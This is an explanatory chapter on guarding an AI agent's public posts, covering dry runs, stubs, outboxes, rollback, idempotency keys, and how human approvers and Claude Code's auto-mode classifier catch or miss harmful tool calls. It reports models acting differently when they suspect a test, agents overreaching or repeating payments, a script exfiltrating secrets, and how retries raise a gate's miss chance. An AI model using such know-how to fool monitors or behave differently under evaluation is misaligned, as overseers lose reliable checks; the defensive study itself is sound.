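Other results from 2026 are also mixed. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were in a test. The same survey mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Searching the transcript for remarks about tests can miss such cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that was trained to do this so that its developers could study the effect.

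None of these studies looked at dry runs of social media posts, where the agent may get an obvious clue such as a post number that leads nowhere. They do affect how much the museum can conclude from a clean result. Suppose the agent completes $n$ independent dry runs without an unwanted write. If it behaved exactly the same way in real runs, the museum could be 95 percent confident that the chance of an unwanted write per run is below

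$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 clean runs, this limit is about 14 percent, which is weak reassurance. If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the real rate could be higher still, and more dry runs of the same kind would not correct for this. An unwanted write in a dry run is more informative than a clean run because it identifies a call the gate should be able to stop, even if the agent made it only because nothing seemed to be at stake.

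### When the platform changes and the stub doesn't

A stub copies a platform's behaviour as the developer knew it when writing the stub. Engineers use the term drift for the mismatch that develops when the platform changes and the stub doesn't. Suppose the platform later lowers the maximum length of a post, or requires a description for every picture. The stub still accepts the old requests, so the agent fails on its first real run after a month of successful dry runs.

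Some stubs are inaccurate from the start. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, compared simulated tools with 14 real ones from Lark, a workplace platform, using 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. Simulations built from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server used its own codes and formats. An agent that has seen only the generic messages may respond differently to the real ones. Simulations built from observations of how the tools behaved came much closer to the real responses.

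A dry run can also replay real responses. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) stores the outputs of real tools and looks for a stored call that matches the agent's new one. If the new call differs in a small detail, a model adapts the stored response, and if it has a different meaning, the simulator returns an error. In the paper's own check, 78.9 percent of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs. Replays make tests repeatable, but the stored answers can go out of date, and some live tools, such as those for weather or share prices, give a different answer to the same request each time. Replay suits reads better than posts, because a new announcement rarely matches an old one and a replayed response would contain the old post's number.

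The usual remedy for drift is a contract test, in which a program regularly sends the same requests to the stub and the live service and compares the responses. *MIRAGE* (2026), which covers simulated stand-ins for the services within a larger program, offers a good standard for the comparison: every response from the stand-in should be one the real service could have returned. Its weaker test compares the status codes and structure of the responses, and its stricter test also compares the values the caller uses, such as the error message or a converted amount.

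For publish_post, the museum could run a contract test every night on a page that only staff can open. The program would publish a short text, then try one that is slightly too long and one with an invalid key. The test should ignore post numbers, which will differ between the stub and the platform. If it compared only structure, it would miss a new length limit whenever the test text was short enough, so it has to include texts just under and just over the limit. Contract tests are writes, so they need their own grant. For boost_post, they cost money unless the platform provides a test mode. A test page may also have different limits from the museum's public page.

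### Why a preview doesn't protect the account

Claude::Agent::DryRun, an add-on for building agents in Perl, previews changes to files without making them. Its documentation on MetaCPAN warns, "DRY-RUN MODE IS FOR PREVIEW ONLY - NOT A SECURITY BOUNDARY".

One reason is that the add-on has to decide which calls are writes before it can intercept them. For commands to the computer, an older setting searched the text for signs of a change. The documentation warns that this search is easy to bypass because a command's text may not show what it will run. The current default allows only commands on an approved list, and the documentation advises against turning it off. architect avoids the problem by treating every command as a write. That is safer, but an agent that tries to run a program's tests gets a stub's answer and never learns whether they passed. Running the command in a snapshot of the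 computer would fix this.

The add-on's treatment of MCP tools matters more for the museum. The add-on can't identify which of these tools write, so by default it lets them all through instead of treating unclassified calls as writes. The museum's publish_post reaches the agent through an MCP server, so a dry run with the default settings would post the announcement on the public page. To prevent this, the museum can list its write tools in a setting, build the dry run into the tools themselves, or add a hook that blocks them. The setting and the hook both depend on someone updating the list whenever the server gains a tool.

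In a dry run, this add-on also runs reads live, including web searches and page fetches, so the agent could still disclose information or encounter planted instructions.

For these cases the documentation recommends controls outside the preview, such as a list of permitted tools and an isolated environment. The museum's simplest control is to give the agent a key that can read but can't publish or pay. If the browser is also logged out, a write that the stub fails to intercept reaches the platform and fails there. Only the nightly contract test needs a key that can publish, and that key should work on the staff page alone.

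## Can a write be held back and released later?

A dry run discards each post after recording it, so the museum still has to start a real run, in which the agent may write something else. A harness can instead hold the post for a check and then send it unchanged.

Engineers working on crash recovery faced this problem long before language models existed. They wanted a program to return to an earlier saved state after a failure and continue from there. This restores the program's own memory and files, but it doesn't undo any message sent since that state was saved. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back. A printer is a typical example, because recovery cannot undo what it has printed. For the museum's agent, the outside world includes the platform and everybody who reads it.

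Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 10:00, the agent publishes the announcement at 10:05, and the computer then crashes. Recovery restores the 10:00 state, which has no record of the post, so the agent publishes it again. Engineers call this the output commit problem. To avoid it, a program must ensure, before it sends anything to the outside world, that it will never need to discard the state that produced the message.

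One solution is to log every unpredictable event, so that a restarted program can repeat its steps and catch up with what it has already sent. This assumes that the program behaves identically when it receives the same events, and a language model may not. *ACRFence* (2026), which examines agents restored from saved states, notes that rounding differences in the processors can change a model's output even when its randomness setting is zero. The harness could log the model's outputs too, but the museum also wants to discard runs in which the agent made a mistake, and replaying a log doesn't undo a public post. The other solution is to delay the message until the run is final.

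### A disposable copy and an outbox

For an agent, this leads to a design with two parts. The agent edits a disposable copy of its workspace and reads its own changes from that copy. When the task ends, the harness either transfers the changes to the real folder or deletes the copy. The museum can't copy the platform's followers in this way, so the harness holds outgoing writes in an outbox until it releases or cancels them, and tells the agent that they are queued.

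*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts calls by whether it can delay or reverse them. In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations and Atomix can cancel the reservations later, but it holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

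An experiment tested this with 500 attempts to send a message that should not go out. In each attempt, the task failed, timed out, relied on outdated information, lost to a parallel plan or was vetoed. The experiment compared several ways of handling the message.

| Treatment of the message | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Send it immediately, with no protection | 500 |
| Send it immediately and compensate afterwards | 400 |
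| Restore a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Hold it until the task is final (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified as reversible or harmless | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older techniques that also hold messages blocked all the unwanted ones, so the result supports holding messages in general rather than Atomix in particular. Holding a message prevents a mistake only if something else detects the problem before release. If the museum's announcement lists Thursday instead of Friday and the task otherwise runs smoothly, the outbox will send it with the wrong day.

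### How Cordon decides what to release

Cordon, the research system whose definition of a commit appears earlier, combines the disposable copy and the outbox with a check of the whole task. It checks what Chen and colleagues call a semantic transaction, which covers everything the agent does for one task, even over several model turns and retries.

In the prepare phase, Cordon accepts the agent's tool calls, applies file changes to the copy and puts outgoing writes in the outbox. It also records which earlier results each step used. In the validate phase, it checks this record, the agent's permissions and the waiting writes together. Then it either commits, which makes the file changes real and releases the approved writes, or aborts, which discards the file changes and the waiting writes. A write that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until that person decides.

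The condition for a commit is

$$\text{commit}(T)\Rightarrow \text{valid}(T,C_t)\land \text{staged}(E)\land \text{recoverable}(W,D)$$

$T$ is the transaction, $E$ its outgoing writes, and $W$ and $D$ its local writes and deletions. As before, $C_t$ stands for the constraints in force at time $t$. A transaction may take effect only if it satisfies the constraints in force at that moment, none of its outgoing writes has been sent, and the harness can still reverse all its local changes.

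Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single call shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and writing to colleagues are both normal, but the message may now disclose the key. At the museum, the agent might read the membership list, summarise recent trends and mention a generous donor in a post. A gate that checks only publish_post gets the friendly text without its source. Cordon's record connects the post to the summary and the summary to the list, so a rule against publishing anything derived from the list can block the post. But such a record is hard to keep accurate, because a model can draw on anything in its context when it writes.

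### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows from areas such as programming, office work and customer support. Each included a risk such as a hidden change to a sensitive file, a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected five too late and missed 26.

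The researchers built this suite themselves, around the kind of risk Cordon addresses, which becomes apparent only over several steps. The adapters were also their own versions of existing defences. The perfect score therefore shows that the mechanism works on the problems it was designed for, but the museum can't use it to estimate how many unwanted posts Cordon would stop.

Cordon did not noticeably reduce an agent's ability to complete harmless tasks. In tests on parts of two standard benchmarks, agents completed 90 percent of the τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and they completed all of the Terminal-Bench tasks either way.

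The delay depended mostly on approvals. The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when an approver accepted every risky action. When Cordon rejected those actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent abandoned the harmful work sooner. Based on the reported averages with and without waiting time, approval took about 12 seconds per task. A curator who is giving a tour will take much longer to approve a post, which will delay it by the same amount.

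Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can identify. They may not cover actions taken through an unsupported plugin, a logged-in browser or a service that changes its behaviour. Once a write has been sent, Cordon can only record what happened and help staff deal with the consequences.

### Running a command before approving it

An outbox entry for `publish_post` contains the text of the post, so a curator can judge it. Shell commands are harder to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build results and rebuilds the program. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project, so an approver can't tell from the command alone what will be removed. In one of the paper's two example projects, it removes only the build folder, while in the other it removes the source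 code and its history.

The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, then executes the command and traces its effects. A short report lists changed files, access to secrets, output and attempts to reach the network. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try a safer way.

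YoloFS, an earlier system, also runs commands on a staged copy of the files, but it shows the changes to the agent and leaves the final review to the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). In 40 percent of the harmful cases where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover what they had lost. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

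Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 programming tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, contains 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is always a false block.

| Protection | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
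|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The six other systems had harmful-outcome rates of at least 14.8 percent on SABER and at least 35.3 percent on YoloFS-Ext. The comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage because its design includes a final review by the user, which these automated runs apparently lacked. On SABER, agents safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6 percent) than without any approval (57.4 percent), partly because they declined or paused more often with Caper.

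When the approving model predicted a command's effects from the files instead of reading the effects Caper had observed, harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9 percent, but the model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. With observed effects, it blocked only 1 percent of them. Predicted effects were too uncertain for the model to allow harmless commands, whereas a real execution showed that nothing bad had happened.

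### Why nobody can try out a post

Caper's method works because restoring the snapshot undoes everything the command did inside the container. It can't undo a message that has left the container, so Wu and colleagues switch off the container's network. In one recorded case, a script that supposedly checked a project's dependencies read a file of secrets and then tried to contact three outside addresses. All the attempts failed, and the report gave the approver enough information to block the command.

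Suppose the museum's agent runs a script that posts the Friday announcement. Caper's report would show that the script read the platform's key and tried to connect to the platform. The approver could tell that the script was probably trying to publish something, but not whether the platform would have accepted the post. The report might not contain the text, because a program that can't connect never sends its message. Caper can likewise show an attempted payment, but it can't make the payment to see what happens and then take the money back.

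Approval would not publish the announcement either, because Caper runs an allowed command only once and keeps the result, here a failed connection. Wu and colleagues suggest that a deployment could send the container's traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder responses. The approver could then read the full request, and the museum could hold it in an outbox for later release. The placeholder responses would have the same weaknesses as a stub's responses in a dry run.

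A script could also behave differently when it runs again, or detect the container and delay its harmful step. Caper is therefore most useful to the museum for changes in the agent's own folder. For posts, the outbox can at least show staff the exact text and guarantee that the text they approve is the text that gets posted.

### What can change while a post waits

Suppose a curator approves the late-opening announcement on Thursday for release on Friday at 3 pm. On Friday at noon a guard falls ill, and the director cancels the late opening. The post was correct when the curator approved it, but if it still goes out at 3 pm, visitors will come for a late opening that has been cancelled.

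Cordon partly addresses this by validating the transaction just before it commits, so the post won't go out if permission has been withdrawn in the meantime. Chen and colleagues also limit each approval to one action, one destination and a time window, so Thursday's approval can't authorise a different post or last indefinitely.

Atomix checks whether the agent's information is still current. When an agent reads the opening hours before writing a post, Atomix can record that the post depends on them. If another task changes the hours while the post waits, Atomix cancels the post and the agent has to start again from the new hours. This works only if the system registers both the read and the change. If someone announces new hours by telephone and nobody updates the file, Atomix cannot detect the change.

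Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested such checks with agents running on three current models. He changed either the data or the agent's permission between planning and execution, and gave the agents tools with strong or weak rules for carrying out writes. Under the strong rules, unsafe writes fell by 50 percentage points. Because he introduced the changes deliberately, this figure measures how much the checks help when something changes, not how often changes occur. A run counted as correct if the agent sensibly did nothing, and a museum evaluating its own outbox should likewise count sensibly cancelled posts as correct.

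The museum can also give each held post an expiry time and have the harness cancel any post not released by then. For the Friday announcement, 6 pm would be reasonable, because a later post would reach few people who could still come. If the wait was long, staff should reread the post before releasing it, because a cheerful announcement can become unsuitable after an accident in the town, even if all its facts are still right.

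### When the next step needs the platform's answer

A post in the outbox has no number yet, so boost_post runs into the same problem as in a dry run. A placeholder helps again, but the harness must also hold the advertisement and insert the real number once the post is published. This lets a curator review the text and the 20-euro budget together.

Holding writes back fails when the agent's next decision depends on the result of an earlier write. If the agent should advertise only when fewer than 100 people have read the announcement after an hour, it can't decide whether to advertise until the announcement has been public for that hour. It also can't queue a whole conversation with a visitor in the outbox, because each reply depends on what the visitor writes. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the steps whose effects must take place together, which are usually only part of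 a long task. The museum could make the announcement one transaction and the advertisement another. The curator would then have to approve twice, but could base the second decision on the actual number of readers.

The harness also releases a group of writes one at a time. Suppose the outbox contains a post announcing a free workshop and a message asking its leader to prepare. The harness publishes the post, then the message fails repeatedly. The museum has now promised a workshop that its leader doesn't know about. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software between the agent and the platforms can ensure that either both writes happen or neither does, because ordinary platforms offer no way to prepare a write and confirm it later together with others. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. Sending the message first would be safer, since the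 leader would forgive an unnecessary request more easily than the public would forgive a cancelled workshop.

### Did the post go out?

After the harness releases a post, the platform may publish it but the response may get lost, leaving the harness with only a timeout. The same timeout could also mean the post was never published. Followers may therefore see the post twice if the harness resends it, or never see it if the harness doesn't.

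Wang describes the difficulty with two possible histories. In $h$ the write took effect, and in $h'$ it did not:

$$\Gamma(h)=\Gamma(h')\quad\text{and}\quad A(h)\cap A(h')=\varnothing$$

$\Gamma$ is what the agent can observe, and $A$ is the set of safe next steps. The first part means that both histories look the same to the agent, and the second that no single step is safe in both. A better model can guess more accurately, but it can still be wrong. The two solutions are for the agent to get information that distinguishes the histories, or for the platform to make the request safe to repeat in both.

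*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of the first. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had to send 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers in a test environment. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments, found the first one and paid the other seven coworkers. In another, it paid the first coworker again. This emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. The benchmark's checker passed both runs because it checked only whether each coworker had received a payment of 200 dollars.

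A harness can make this check a fixed step. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes wrapping each tool in code that checks for the intended result before retrying. For publish_post, the wrapper would search the museum's page for the announcement. Some platforms take a while to show new content, so an immediate search could miss a post that went through. The wrapper should wait and search again before it retries.

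The second solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness sends with a request. The platform stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of publishing a second post. In Wang's experiment, tools with keys and similar protections reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points when the response was lost after a successful write. He caused every fault deliberately, and the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

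The key has to stay the same when the agent retries, so the model should not create it. *ACRFence* describes an agent that transfers money, returns to a saved state and repeats the transfer with a new identifier, so the bank accepts it as a new transfer. An outbox avoids this if the harness assigns the key when the write first enters the outbox, saves the write and the key before sending anything, and uses the saved key for every attempt. Restoring the agent to an earlier state must not also restore the outbox.

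Deriving the key from the text of the request can let duplicates through and block legitimate posts. If the agent rewords the announcement after a timeout, the new text gets a new key and the platform publishes both versions. If the museum posts "We are open until 9 pm this Friday" every week, a key based on the text could block the second week's post. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recordings of agents whose programs had failed after making some of their changes. Keys based on content would have matched every harmful write in only 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recovery attempts. In 30 episodes, they would also have matched writes that the task required.

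Even perfect keys would not prevent all of the harm. About two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, but in the others the agent deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A key can't stop a wrong order the first time the agent places it.

Keys also work only if every system between the agent and the platform supports them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a key for changes made through its ordinary web interface but not for those made through its MCP version. A museum whose platform supports keys should therefore confirm that its MCP server passes them on.

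If the platform supports no keys and a search is inconclusive, the harness should stop and ask a person. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a write that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. For the museum, a missing announcement is usually easier to fix than a duplicate payment.

### Undo instead of waiting

Staff would not need to hold and check writes beforehand if they could undo the bad ones. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results, arguing that people often find a result easier to judge than the code that will produce it. Their system, GoEx, pairs each action with one that reverses it where possible. When an action can't be reversed, the system limits the possible damage, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it.

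The argument is good for a database change, where the code may be hard to understand and the database can restore its earlier state. It is much weaker for a public post. A curator can read the announcement as easily in the outbox as on the page, so publishing it first adds little information. Staff can learn how readers react only after the post is published, and by then undoing it no longer restores the earlier situation.

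It can also be hard to identify the right reversal. Patil and colleagues point out that a function for deleting Slack messages may take the number of messages as an argument, so an undo with the wrong number would remove other people's messages. GoEx can use a language model to suggest the reversal and then record whether it worked, so the model may get the reversal wrong once for each kind of action. Developers who want guaranteed reversals have to supply the pairs of actions and reversals themselves.

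"Undo send" in an email program usually works by holding the message in an outbox for a few seconds. The program then sends the message and removes the undo button.

Once a write has gone out, the museum needs a compensating action, a second write that repairs as much of the damage as possible. This might mean cancelling an advertisement, refunding a ticket or publishing a correction. Compensation can't recall a message, as the Atomix experiment showed. It works better for the hotel reservation, which the agent can cancel for a fee.

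Compensation has to be prepared in advance, because default-off permissions also apply to the repair. If delete_post is off, the agent can't remove its own mistaken announcement. The museum could give the harness permission to delete only posts this agent published in the past hour. But a visible correction may be better than deletion, because it does more to help followers who have already read the mistake.

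Few agent systems prepare for such repairs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, examined 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the museum's file of opening hours contained an error, staff could then find and correct every post and message that relied on the file.

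## Who approves a write, and how reliably?

Holding the museum's announcement in an outbox helps only if the approver, whether a curator or a second language model, notices that it says Thursday instead of Friday. In 2026 studies of how often people and models stop harmful calls, people often did badly.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's Claude Code used to need its user's approval for most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a model called the classifier decides whether to allow them instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for Team customers, and in August 2026 it became the default for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports that change with a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor.

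The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

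People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, a decline called approval fatigue. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, since even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have found shell commands hard to read, brought a habit of approving from their own work, or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs, but the study can't separate these explanations.

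A curator who answers for the museum's page has more reason to read a request than a paid tester with nothing to lose, so the 13.6 percent is a poor estimate for curators, though it shows how badly a prompt can work. The classifier's 89 percent applies to commands that were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably be harder for it too. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, in support of a change it wanted to make, and reported no false blocks for either the testers or the classifier.

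The published counts also allow a calculation of how much the testers would have added to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 13.6 percent overall, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A second approver adds less than its own detection rate suggests when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

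### How people answer prompts at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in its earlier account of auto mode. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if two requests in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8 percent. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since users also reject plans when they change their minds about what they want. But the rejections do suggest that people read plans and form an opinion of them.

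Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, settings that let matching commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters, which is nearly as permissive because interpreters run whatever code they receive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Users usually write rules this broad because they are tired of being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

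*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use programming agents, found similar habits. Of those surveyed, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The most common kind was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36 percent), which would include a public post. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

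Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Reminding curators of past accidents would probably do little to make them review more closely.

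Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, less often approved actions without close review for four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation in a self-selected sample, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the real share is higher, since people tend to describe themselves favourably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. However, 76.6 percent said they looked harder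 at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, users are more likely to carefully read a request to post than a request to search files, provided the prompt makes clear that the agent will post something.

### Approving a post that nobody requested

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of curators, who aren't programmers and would mostly be approving things other than code. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount involved.

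The first group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows what share of the prompts for unrequested actions participants approved.

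| Unrequested action | Prompt for every action | Prompt when the model passed it on | Prompt under the user's own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a 25-dollar airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add 12-dollar travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
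| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group stopped about 60 percent of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan's participants read ordinary sentences instead of shell commands, and seven of their 18 requests were doubtful, which gave them reason to stay alert. The session also took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. Even so, one in five approved a public post that nobody had asked for. Some participants may have approved unrequested actions because they liked the idea, which is the most likely explanation for the airport call.

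Seven of the ten prompts the second group received were for unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46 percent of those actions. Filtering prompts down to a short list of suspicious requests saves people time, but this study gives no sign that it makes them more attentive or improves their judgement.

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They stopped only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, and the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant clicked "allow". The comparison is limited because only people who had chosen "ask" received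 these prompts, so they may have been more permissive to begin with, and because Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended.

The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. This is a reason for the museum to keep refusing actions that are off by default, rather than asking the curator to approve each one. A busy curator might approve a boost_post that the gate would have refused.

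### How auto mode decides

The classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the results because strangers' instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions, so a line such as "never delete a post" guides both the agent and the classifier.

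This makes the classifier harder to mislead, but it also prevents the classifier from checking facts the agent has looked up. Suppose a curator writes "announce that we are open late on Friday" and the agent drafts a post about Thursday. The classifier receives both texts and could flag the mismatch, although Anthropic built it to detect danger, not such errors. If the curator instead writes "announce the late opening listed in the calendar", the classifier can't check the day because it doesn't receive the calendar entry.

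It works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage is mainly meant to approve harmless calls that the first one flagged.

Some calls never reach the classifier:

- The owner's "deny" rules block a call beforehand, and explicit "ask" rules send it to a person.
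- Tools that only read or search files run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
- Narrow allow-rules still apply, while auto mode suspends the very broad ones.

Anyone who writes a narrow rule assumes they have foreseen every argument a permitted command might take. Anthropic warns that this assumption can be wrong and offers a setting that suspends all allow-rules for shell commands, so that the classifier reviews those commands. If the museum's agent ran in Claude Code, a publish_post call through an MCP server would go to the classifier unless a rule covered it. An "ask" rule for publish_post and boost_post would send those two calls to a curator and leave the rest to the classifier.

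The classifier distinguishes a general request from permission for a specific action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history, but a message that names that action does. For a few actions, even an explicit request is not enough. The built-in example is sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, which users can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

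When the classifier refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total during a session, Claude Code returns the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because the connection failed, the call does not run, according to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes. When a hook crashes, however, Claude Code lets the call proceed by default.

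The limit on repeated refusals is useful because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it missed 17 percent of harmful calls and its errors were independent, an agent that made three attempts at the same harmful act would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1-0.83^3\approx 0.43$$

Real attempts resemble each other, so the gate's errors on them are not independent and the true figure is probably lower. But if an agent can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that the gate eventually misses is much higher than its miss rate for a single call.

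### How often the classifier is wrong

The 17 percent comes from tests Anthropic published in March 2026. Anthropic measured false blocks on real tool calls by its own employees. It also measured misses on two sets of harmful calls, one of real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted and one of invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
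|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful calls missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful calls missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false blocks would lead users to go back to working without a gate.

The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

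To get a sense of these rates, assume that an agent makes 10,000 calls and 20 of them are harmful:

$$20\times 0.17\approx 3 \qquad\qquad 9{,}980\times 0.004\approx 40$$

Of 20 harmful calls, the gate lets about three through and stops 17, along with about 40 harmless ones. Roughly seven in ten refusals are mistakes, even though the gate almost never blocks a harmless call. The miss rate is based on 52 cases, and its interval implies that between two and six of the 20 harmful calls would pass. The number 20 is made up. The false-block rate comes from everyday work and the miss rate from a collection of incidents, so combining them assumes that harmful calls in everyday work are about as hard to recognise as those in the collection.

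The 40 mistaken refusals do little harm if the agent can finish its task another way, but the three misses could do much more. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a curator's instruction to "make sure people hear about Friday" as permission for a 300-euro boost_post. The curator knows what the instruction meant and, if they read the request, would judge it better than the classifier.

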